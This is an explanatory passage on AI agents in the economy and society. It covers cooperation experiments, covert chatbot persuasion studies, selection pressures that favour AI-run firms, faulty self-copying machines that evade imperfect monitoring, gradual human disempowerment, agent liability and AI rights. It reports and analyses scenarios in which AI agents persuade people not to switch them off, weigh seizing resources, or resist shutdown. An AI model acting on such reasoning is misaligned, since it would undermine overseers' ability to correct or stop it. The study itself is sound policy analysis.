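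Suppose that a clear run is worth 3 to a driver, giving way is worth 2 and a crash is worth 0 to both drivers. Drivers who take turns each earn 3 + 2 = 5 over two rounds. With autosteering, both cars swerve at the last moment, so if both drivers go straight, each gets about 2 instead of 0. Going straight is then never worse than giving way, and it is better when the other driver gives way. Both drivers therefore go straight, and each earns about 4 over two rounds instead of 5.

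The experiment compared this system with autobraking, which stopped the car once but left the driver to decide what to do next. Half of the pairs could send two preset messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
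| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In an additional test, 15 pairs lost autosteering after five rounds. They did not give way significantly more often afterwards, but the test had too few pairs and rounds to show whether the habit would have returned later. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that a more realistic setting encouraged drivers to communicate and return favours, but autosteering outweighed this effect.

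In the colouring game, all the players in a network benefited from the same solution, so a bot that disturbed a bad arrangement helped everyone. On the road, each driver wanted the other to yield, and the risk of a crash gave them a reason to reach an agreement. Autosteering removed that reason, while autobraking gave drivers more time to respond to the risk.

By the standard of the colouring game, autosteering was an improvement. Drivers who had it crashed less, and among pairs that could send messages they earned $0.65 a round, compared with $0.56 for drivers without assistance. But drivers were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, and with autosteering people almost stopped giving way. A city that measured only journey times and accidents might not notice this loss until the system failed and drivers had to negotiate again.

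### What share of agents sustains cooperation?

Evolutionary models can cover longer periods and larger populations than experiments can. In these models, people tend to copy whatever earns more, while the AI agents usually follow a fixed rule. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) report in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that a small share of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in existing models, though the benefit depends on how strongly people favour the strategies that earn most.

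A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let people and agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner, so that cheats always earn more than cooperators. A share z of the population consists of agents that always cooperate, and a share y of the people cooperate. From time to time, each person looks at a random member who behaves differently, and copies that member with probability 1 − q if they earn more and q if they earn less. The share of cooperating people then changes at a rate proportional to

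(1 − y)[zq − y(1 − z)(1 − 2q)].

Cooperation spreads to everyone if the expression in square brackets is still positive as y approaches 1, which requires z to exceed (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

| Chance q of copying someone who earns less | Share of agents needed for everyone to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 4% |
| 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0 | no share is enough |

A small share of agents is therefore enough only if people hardly care who earns more. People must also be willing to copy agents. If people copy only one another, cooperation dies out in this model no matter how many agents there are. This threshold differs from the critical mass in the naming game, where people eventually benefit from switching because everyone gains by matching.

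Agents that always cheat can destroy cooperation, and here the important factor is how long relationships last. Suppose that people face the same payoffs as the two traders in the discussion of enforcement, stay with one partner and remain honest until that partner cheats. If agents that always cheat make up a share d of the population, honesty pays as long as

d < (4δ − 2)/(3δ − 1),

where δ is the chance of another round. The limit is 94% when δ is 0.9, 50% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.52. Lasting relationships can thus survive among a majority of cheats, provided that people can recognise their partners. In large anonymous groups, far fewer cheats are enough to undermine cooperation.

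*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) applies similar methods to bargaining. Some members propose a split and others accept or refuse it. "Samaritan" agents always make the same generous offer, or refuse anything less, while people imitate strategies that do well. The measure of success is how much time the population spends in each state in the long run.

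Han and colleagues point out that such models usually treat agents as independent, whereas a company may coordinate all the agents it owns. If one operator's helpful agents made up 20% of a population, a single update could make them all harmful. The models also leave out many differences between people and between societies, and changes in the law. They are therefore more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for setting a safe share of agents.

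### How far chatbots change opinions

AI agents can also influence what people want from their institutions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and prepared for them. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After accounting for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average.

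The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

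In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. These effects faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

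All these people had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose what to talk about. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

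The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance, although a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a slight effect. The covert chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Users who did encounter it changed little, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

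The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. The covert instructions were also restrained, because users would notice a pushier chatbot more easily. Even so, users of the covert version rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

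The result is reassuring about chatbots that wait for a question, but less so about AI agents that can start conversations. A campaign's agent can choose the subject and contact millions of people, though it still has to keep them talking. The policy conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Human campaigners push in different directions, so their efforts partly cancel out, but one widely used model could push everyone the same way. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters would then change 100,000 votes. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could detect such an effort by regularly asking the model the same questions.

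### From groups of four or twenty to billions

Experiments with groups of four or twenty can show that a mechanism exists and under which conditions it operates, but not how strong it would be among billions of people or what share of agents a society can absorb.

One reason is that incentives change with group size. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it. With the same multiplier and a thousand players, it would return 0.0015, and no one could notice what any single member did. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, whereas norms may take years to form or decay. The bots in these experiments mostly followed scripts, while companies will revise their agents in response to what people do.

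A larger sample doesn't solve this problem by itself. The experiment by Velez and colleagues had 3,160 participants, but each used the chatbot separately, so it could not measure what happens when people repeat an argument to friends or when a rival campaign uses its own agents.

Small experiments are most informative about what people also do in small groups outside the laboratory. Drivers on a narrow road meet in pairs, so if automation makes each pair slightly less considerate, the effect could add up across a country. Shirado and colleagues warn, however, that busy roads bring together many strangers, who may follow local customs or repay one stranger's favour by helping another.

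Field evidence would help most. Ostrom's laboratory work on the commons involved groups of eight, but it was convincing because studies of hundreds of real fisheries, forests and canals had found similar patterns. Researchers could start gathering similar evidence on mixed populations of people and AI agents by comparing workplaces or towns that adopt agents early with similar ones that adopt them later.

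## How copying and competition could shift resources away from people

If firms that hand their work to AI agents grow faster than the rest, agents will do a growing share of the economy's work, even if no existing firm changes how it operates. This shift would be gradual, unlike a market crash. A comparison of towns or firms that adopt agents early with those that adopt them late could miss it, because the relative sizes of the two groups may change.

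### Selection without biology

Biologists call this process selection, but it doesn't require genes. It happens wherever things vary and some versions get copied or funded more than others. Suppose listeners skip songs with long introductions, and record companies pay for more songs like the ones listeners finish. Introductions will get shorter, though nobody set out to shorten them.

Now suppose that firms run by AI agents account for 1% of economic activity and grow 10% a year faster than the rest. At the start there is €1 of AI-run activity for every €99 of other activity, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.1 each year. The two sides are equal when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which takes

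t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 years.

With a growth advantage of 50%, the AI-run share reaches half in about 11 years. In the slower, 48-year case, the early stages are easy to overlook because the share is still only 9% after 24 years. The rest of the economy can still grow during this time. If it grows 2% a year, it is 2.6 times as large after 48 years, even though its share has fallen from 99% to half.

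Few growth advantages last half a century, because rivals copy successful methods and markets fill up. A large AI-run share also isn't necessarily bad for people. A bakery with no employees can still bake for people and pay its profits into a pension fund. The danger is greater when firms grow faster by giving people less. Suppose two firms each earn 12% a year on their capital. One firm's owners withdraw 10 points to spend on themselves, so it grows 2%. The other firm's owners reinvest everything, so it grows 12%. The gap is roughly the 10% advantage in the example, and it comes entirely from spending less on people.

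In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, an early paper on this danger, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition can spread harmful behavior among AI agents even if no developer wants it. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will sometimes earn more and firms will copy it. Firms that check every decision will lose business to firms that stop checking, and agents that persuade people not to switch them off will last longer. To counter this, Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

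In a reply summarised in *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Simon Friederich and a co-author object that not all selection resembles natural selection. Farmers decide which cattle breed, which has made cattle tamer. Developers likewise decide which models to train further and copy. The objection is strong for current AI agents, which mostly depend on developers and operators to spread. But breeders can select only for what they notice, and people who bred bulldogs for their looks also bred dogs that struggle to breathe. The critics accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

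### A market in which machines copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether a competitive market would eliminate faults that buyers can't see clearly. In its model, firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine makes consumption goods and new machines, and installs its own software in the new ones. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine.

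In a numerical example of the model, machines last one period and H of them together produce 4H/(1 + H/100) units. With 100 machines, each makes two units, one to replace itself and one for people to consume. People therefore consume 100 units, the most this economy can provide. With 300 machines sharing the same electricity, each makes only enough to replace itself, so nothing is left for people.

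Now a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 copies and 0.99 units of goods. If a new machine sells for the same price as a unit of goods, the firm that runs the faulty machine earns as much as before and has no reason to object. The number of faulty machines grows 1% per generation, while normal machines only replace themselves.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, market prices can solve this problem. Buyers pay nothing for faulty machines, so a firm that runs one earns 0.99 from its goods but pays 1 for electricity. The firm cuts the machine's power, and the faulty line dies out.

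Ely and Szentes then suppose that buyers see only an imprecise count of the copies the seller's machine made. Let the error be at most 0.1 in either direction, with its probability falling linearly to zero at that limit. The count for a healthy machine never exceeds 1.1, so buyers can destroy all copies from any machine whose count does. But if a machine makes 1.01 copies, its count exceeds 1.1 only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. The faulty line gains 1% per generation and loses 0.5%, so it still spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies would be caught 12.5% of the time, which is more than its 5% gain, so its line would die out.

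More precise readings don't remove the problem, because halving a small fault halves its advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. A small enough fault therefore always spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Owning everything doesn't protect people, because machines and electricity both have a price of zero in this equilibrium.

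### What the result depends on

The proof works only if errors near the limit are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would measure above 1.1 about 5% of the time. If buyers destroyed the copies that did, its line would die out, as would the line of any other machine that makes too many copies. However, few real measurements have such a sharp limit on their errors.

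Buyers in the model also trust every reading that a healthy machine could have given. In the example, they could stop all faulty lines from becoming more common by rejecting the copies of any machine whose reading is in the top 2% for healthy machines. But nearly all of those copies are healthy, so no single buyer gains by rejecting them. A regulator would have to require it, which would mean losing about 2% of healthy machines.

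Inheritance is just as important. People in the model can't change the software, so each fault passes to the next generation. Today developers usually distribute software from a master copy. An owner can stop faults from being passed on by reinstalling an approved version on every new machine, as long as that version is sound and faulty machines can't interfere.

The model also assumes that doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves, and that the model should allow more kinds of contracts between people and machines.

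Finally, the theorem compares equilibria but does not cover how long it takes to move between them. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-spreading fault in the example takes about 930 generations to spread from 1% of machines to half. With errors ten times smaller, it would take about 92,000. Better monitoring therefore slows the spread greatly, even though it never makes the good equilibrium stable. The time in years depends on how quickly one generation of machines or software replaces another.

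### Why states and firms serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no machines copy themselves. Institutions serve people partly because people direct them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that consents to its rule, and a firm needs workers and customers. If AI agents do the work, institutions need people less. People's direct control also weakens, because a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' labour, and people without wages have less to spend.

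Each decision along the way can be sensible. A ministry that replaces clerks with agents saves money and may answer letters faster. Resources can shift away from people without any agent seeking power or any person planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another, since firms that profit from agents can lobby for favourable rules and AI-written media can influence what voters want. Solving the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people rely more on the state while it has less need of them.

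Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when people's share of resources and influence falls, even if they grow richer, as in the growth example. They call it absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. For example, people who depend on a water company haven't lost control of it if they can still replace its managers.

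The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026) uses it to argue that governments should tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before losing the incentive to look after citizens. But the paper goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little political say, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would become poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

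Resources could start shifting away from people while most still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI rather than with autonomous agents. If these teams outcompete others because their human members let the AI decide, work could gradually reflect human values less, even though a person approves all of it.

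### Ownership, votes and comparative advantage

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply, argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will own the machines and receive the income from them, as long as the law doesn't let AI systems keep earnings of their own. Capable AI advisers could invest that income for them. The likely result would be extreme wealth and power for a few people rather than a loss of control by everyone. The paper gives a rough guess that, if developers solve the problem of making AI do what people want, universal disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI.

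This reply is convincing about owners but offers little to people who own almost nothing. Owners can also fall behind other owners. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that industrialists started with less wealth than landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned more than land. The landowners kept their estates, though, so their loss was relative. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and in an economy without wages, shareholders who lost their shares could not earn a living by working, as people who lose their savings can now.

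The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers what happens if AI systems with their own aims save more than people do. Suppose they control 1% of resources and use all of it to influence the long-term future, while people use only a tenth of their 99%. The AI systems then have 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of that influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss for people rather than a continuing decline, and says the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers.

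Voting and regulation are stronger protections in one respect, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments could tax any AI earnings at more than 50%, that a few leading states and companies could coordinate, and that slow change leaves time to respond. But people can keep formal authority after losing real power, as the British king still approves every law but in practice decides none of them. Competition among states could also weaken these protections, since firms may leave a country that taxes agents heavily, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may not wait for the public's approval.

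*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted and for including too little detail about the social processes involved. For example, mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI agents long before the state could manage without its voters.

Trade can benefit even a partner who is worse at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an agent can write 100 reports or 20 lesson plans in an hour, and a teacher can write one of either. In the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the agent could write five reports, but the teacher could write only one. If the teacher writes lesson plans and trades each for more than one but fewer than five reports, both the teacher and the agent's principal gain.

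However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If running the agent costs €1 an hour and anyone can start another, a lesson plan costs five cents, so the teacher, who takes an hour to write one, can't earn more than five cents an hour. Comparative advantage protects wages better when computing power is scarce or when customers insist on a person. For example, some parents will pay for a human teacher even if an agent teaches equally well.

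Together, the replies suggest that a small group gaining control is more likely than everyone losing it. The two outcomes may feel similar to most people, because they own little capital.

### A model of stable coexistence

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) examines the conditions under which people and AI systems can benefit each other without one side dominating. In a version with two quantities, x is people's well-being and y is the development of AI. Each receives constant support b, declines at rate d in proportion to its own size, and grows at rate m in proportion to the other. Well-being therefore changes at the rate b − dx + my. If d is greater than m, both settle at b/(d − m). With b = d = 1, that level is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. When m exceeds 1, the two push each other up without limit.

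The full model covers many people and AI systems, with physical, psychological and social effects. It is certain to settle at a single equilibrium, whatever its starting point, if

λ_min(Q + γG + λK) > δλ_max(M).

The left side is the weakest combined restraint from self-limitation (Q), governance (G) and penalties on conflict (K). The right side is the strongest mutual reinforcement (M), and γ, λ and δ are weights. Stronger governance makes the condition easier to meet, while mutual benefit makes it harder, for the same reason that all-positive effects destabilised networks in Allesina and Tang's analysis. Meeting the condition ensures that the system settles, but it doesn't ensure that people are well off.

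Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version. The coexistence index is high when human well-being, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low.

| Governance | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Recovery time after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 23.2 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 41.4 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 67.8 |

Of the 1,225 simulated combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7% in a state with little benefit for either side. The initial level of AI development mattered most. The condition above allows only one outcome and the simulation has three, so the theorem and the simulation describe different situations. The percentages aren't real-world probabilities, because Chakraborty chose the equations and starting points without fitting them to data. Strict governance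 scores badly partly because the index treats AI development as good in itself.

### What labour's share of income can show

If AI agents were already diverting resources from people, the effect might appear in labour's share of income. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60%. Broader measures give higher figures because they also count part of self-employed people's earnings as labour income.

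A fall in labour's share of income would fit the argument that people are becoming less necessary to the economy, but would be weak evidence for it. The share was drifting down for decades before AI agents existed, and economists have blamed global trade, weaker unions and the growth of large firms with few employees. Agents probably do too little work so far to have moved the share much. PitchBook estimates that they handle $200 billion of work in total, while one percentage point of US income is more than $300 billion.

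A steady labour share would not be reassuring either. In the growth example, the AI-run share rises from 1% to only 2.6% in the first ten years, a change that ordinary swings in profits and wages could hide. The labour share also doesn't measure who owns the capital or who makes the decisions. It could fall a long way without making most people poorer if pension funds owned most of the machines. People could also lose control without any change in the labour share, for example if staff approved whatever their agents proposed.

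Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many important decisions AI systems make. Neither measure would show whether people could take those decisions back. A city could test that by withdrawing AI agents from one public service for a week and recording how much of the work the service's staff could still do.

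## Identity, liability and the terms on which agents enter the economy

Whether people keep the income that agents produce depends partly on who may own property and who must pay for damage. Lawmakers have already answered these questions, though imperfectly, for one nonhuman actor, the corporation.

### The corporation as a precedent

A corporation can own a warehouse, sign a lease and go to court. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that people would be less willing to sign contracts with an unregistered firm. A court can't imprison a firm that causes harm, but it can seize the firm's assets. Delaware, where many large US companies register, also requires directors to be human, so a court can question them.

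However, a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A man badly injured by one of the cabs tried to sue the owner personally. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of money did not by itself make the owner liable.

Thinly funded companies also have less reason to be careful. Suppose a company can earn €500 by cutting a corner that causes €20,000 of harm, and the victim has a one in ten chance of winning damages. A company with ample assets has an expected loss of €2,000, so it won't cut the corner. A company with assets of €1,000 can lose only that much, so its expected loss is €100, which is less than the €500 it would earn.

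Company owners can also stay anonymous. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners. By March 2025 the US Treasury had also exempted companies created in the United States from a federal duty to report their owners. Courts sometimes hold owners personally liable, for example when the owners have mixed the company's money with their own, but the victim has to find them first.

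### Which agent did it?

A company remains one company while its staff come and go, but a group of AI agents may lack that continuity. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user whose AI assistant offers to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an online mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

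Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean a link from each action to a responsible person. They argue that the law will also need "thick identity", which means sorting AI instances into lasting units that each pursue one set of goals. Even a principal who chose and instructed an agent carefully may be unable to foresee what it does, and in that case making the principal pay won't prevent the harm. A penalty on the agent might prevent it, if the penalty takes away money or computing power that the agent needs for its task. For this to work, the agent has to take the possible loss into account when it plans, but it doesn't have to feel fear.

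A penalty has to fall on the right unit, which may be a single agent or a group of copies. Suppose Betty misbehaves and her identical twin Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and only a penalty on both will deter them. Copies of an AI agent could be like either pair of twins, and researchers can't yet tell which by examining the model.

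The number of participants in a market depends on how its rules treat copies. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated 16 providers, 16 exact copies of their planning software and eight customers with 64 tasks. Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new supplier that owed the work and received the payment. Under the second, the copies were licensed capacity, so the original owners were paid and temporary agents without accounts did the work. Under the third, each copy was a successor that shared its original's duties but not its money. The software did the same work at the same times in all three cases, but the market had 40 participants under the first and third sets of rules and 24 under the second. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show which rules work best when an agent fails to deliver.

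### The price of a free new name

Penalties no longer deter a cheat who can return under a new name, as in the earlier example of the two traders. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation a group loses because of this. In their model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but new names are free. Newcomers replace a share α of the participants each round.

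To discourage cheats from changing names, established members make newcomers "pay their dues" by cheating them with some probability q, while the newcomers stay honest. An established member who cheats an honest partner gains 1. On returning as a newcomer, that person loses an average of 2q when meeting an established member, and also gives up the chance to collect dues from others. Since a participant is still there in the next round with probability 1 − α, the dues deter cheating if

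(1 − α)[2q(1 − α) + qα] ≥ 1,

which simplifies to q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

If α is 0.1, participants stay for ten rounds on average, and established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Participants would earn 10 on average if everyone were honest, but this cheating reduces their earnings by about 5%. If they stay for only four rounds on average, the cheating rate rises to 76% and the loss to 14%. Names that are easy to replace therefore do more harm when participants come and go quickly, as agents do when their operators start them for a single task.

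Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement can do much better in a large group where a few people make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. For example, if everyone trusted newcomers but stopped cooperating for good after any offence, a single slip would end cooperation for the whole group.

An entry fee would make it safe to trust newcomers, but the right fee depends on how rich participants are. In Friedman and Resnick's example, losing a given sum hurts rich participants only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and rejoining (0.9 × 0.01 × 111 ≈ 1). Poor participants can expect to earn at most 10, so they would stay out.

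Their own remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and then signs the identifier without seeing it, as one might sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other participants know that the holder has only one such identifier in that marketplace, but not who the holder is.

An AI agent's identifier would have to belong to its principal, so that a thousand copies of the agent share one reputation. Someone would still have to check that applicants for identifiers are real people, and a principal with a bad record could pay to use other people's identifiers.

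### Who should answer for an agent?

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between an agent and its principal to a number plate, which connects a car to a person through a registry. The link need not be public. Courts could look up the principal's name, while a shop would learn only that a real person was responsible. An agent's ID could also carry certificates, for example about which tools it may use and how much it may do without approval. Other agents could then avoid agents without the right certificates, much as browsers warn about insecure websites.

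These systems have practical limits. People can strip labels from digital content, and an ID is useless if nobody else recognises it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, adds that behaviour can't identify an agent, because the same instruction may lead to different actions each time. The survey describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that the agent can be traced to a person.

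Identifying an agent's principal doesn't settle whether the principal should pay for the harm the agent causes. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that every agent must have a registered person who is liable for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and principals are usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. If someone tells an agent to go and make a million dollars, it is hard to say where that authority ends. A stricter rule would compensate more victims but discourage some useful work, and it would achieve little when the principal has no money.

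Hadfield and Koh also discuss legal personhood, which would let people sue the agent itself. The agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Under either approach, somebody has to decide how long an agent's record should last. A permanent record deters cheating, but it may exclude an agent for one accident or concentrate trade on a few agents with long histories.

### Companies run by agents

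Arbel and colleagues try to combine these routes in an "algorithmic corporation". People listed in a registry would own it, but AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key. That agent could use the key to sign contracts or to issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop would check each signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. The law would treat every act under a valid key as the company's own. In the story of the home network, investigators could follow the chain of keys from the unauthorised connection to the company and its owner.

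The design is also meant to produce thick identity without anyone having to read the agents' goals. A manager that gives a powerful key to an agent with different goals may lose the company's money, so it has reason to choose carefully. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money for computing and disappear, while the rest should behave like single agents with consistent goals. This prediction is based mainly on how human firms behave. The rule about keys would also make stolen keys very valuable. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million agent access tokens.

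Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough principals to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose whom to deal with, and some buyers and sellers both prefer secrecy. They want the law to require agents to show credentials for significant transactions and to require businesses to check those credentials, as banks must check their customers. Such a rule could start in areas like finance and health care.

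They would give the owners limited liability, partly to encourage registration and partly because penalties can't deter harm that an owner couldn't prevent. But this brings back the problem of the taxi companies, since an operator could put each risky agent in its own nearly empty company. Arbel and colleagues reply that many companies would be a burden to register and fund, and that courts should be quick to hold owners liable for doing this. Compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly. With €20,000 of cover, the company in the earlier example could pay its victim, and the insurer would have a reason to charge careless companies more.

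Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 and argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful for crime. Such companies could also speed up the shift of resources away from people. Arbel and colleagues reply that voters could tax these companies or limit their size, and that an owner could withdraw the assets and close the company. These safeguards work only while governments and owners are willing and able to use them.

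### Would rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein argue in other work that rights to own property and make contracts could make capable AI systems safer, because a system that gains from peace has less reason to fight. Suppose a system could try to seize resources worth 100 to it, with a 20% chance of success and nothing if it fails, so the attempt is worth 20 on average. If the system owns nothing and people may delete it at any time, peace might be worth only 5 to it. If it can keep what it earns and peace is worth 30, it does better by cooperating. But if its chance of success later rises to 40%, the attempt is worth 40 on average, and the system does better by trying to seize the resources even though it has the same rights.

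*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of the computing power they need and of their weights, the numbers that make up a model. It argues that even very powerful systems would respect the arrangement, partly because it would protect them from one another. That is plausible among systems of similar strength, but a system far stronger than the rest would need little protection. Permanent rights would also make it hard for people to correct a mistake.

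Critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari fear that giving AI systems rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer that US law already allows reversible limits, such as quarantine and detention before trial, on the liberty of people with full rights. Pausing a system while preserving its weights and memory is more like these limits than like an execution. The problem hardly arises for AI systems with only the legal status of a corporation, since a state can dissolve a corporation. Alexander and Simon don't propose rights for current AI systems.

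Their answer shows that rights and an off-switch can coexist in law, but the switch also has to work in practice. Pausing one copy achieves little if others keep running, and a hearing before the pause could give a fast agent time to act. Their answer also doesn't protect people who rely on income from machines, because AI systems with property rights could keep that income.

### A partly separate economy

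Governments could limit how far agents' dealings affect everyone else, instead of changing what agents may own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily they and the human economy affect each other. They expect an undesigned and highly permeable economy unless something changes, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. A sealed economy would be safe for testing but have little other use, because its agents couldn't pay for anything outside it, such as a hotel room.

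As a compromise, agents could trade in their own currency. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. One gives up the room and receives agent currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. People would supervise exchanges between this currency and ordinary money, or rules would limit them.

For example, suppose agents hold currency worth €100 million and can convert at most €5 million a day into euros. If a crash makes everyone want to sell, the limit slows the outflow and gives supervisors time to respond. But a sound firm that needs €8 million today to pay a supplier also has to wait. Holders who see trouble coming may rush to convert before the limit is reached, as traders may have rushed to sell before China's market halts in 2016. The limit also protects outsiders better than it does the agents' principals, who still own the currency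 that has lost value.

Partial separation wouldn't by itself make the agent economy fair. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and agents may negotiate far more often than people do. Giving everyone the same starting budget in agent currency wouldn't remove this advantage. Voluntary separation is also hard to achieve, because each firm can gain by letting its agents trade directly with the rest of the economy.

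### What current law covers

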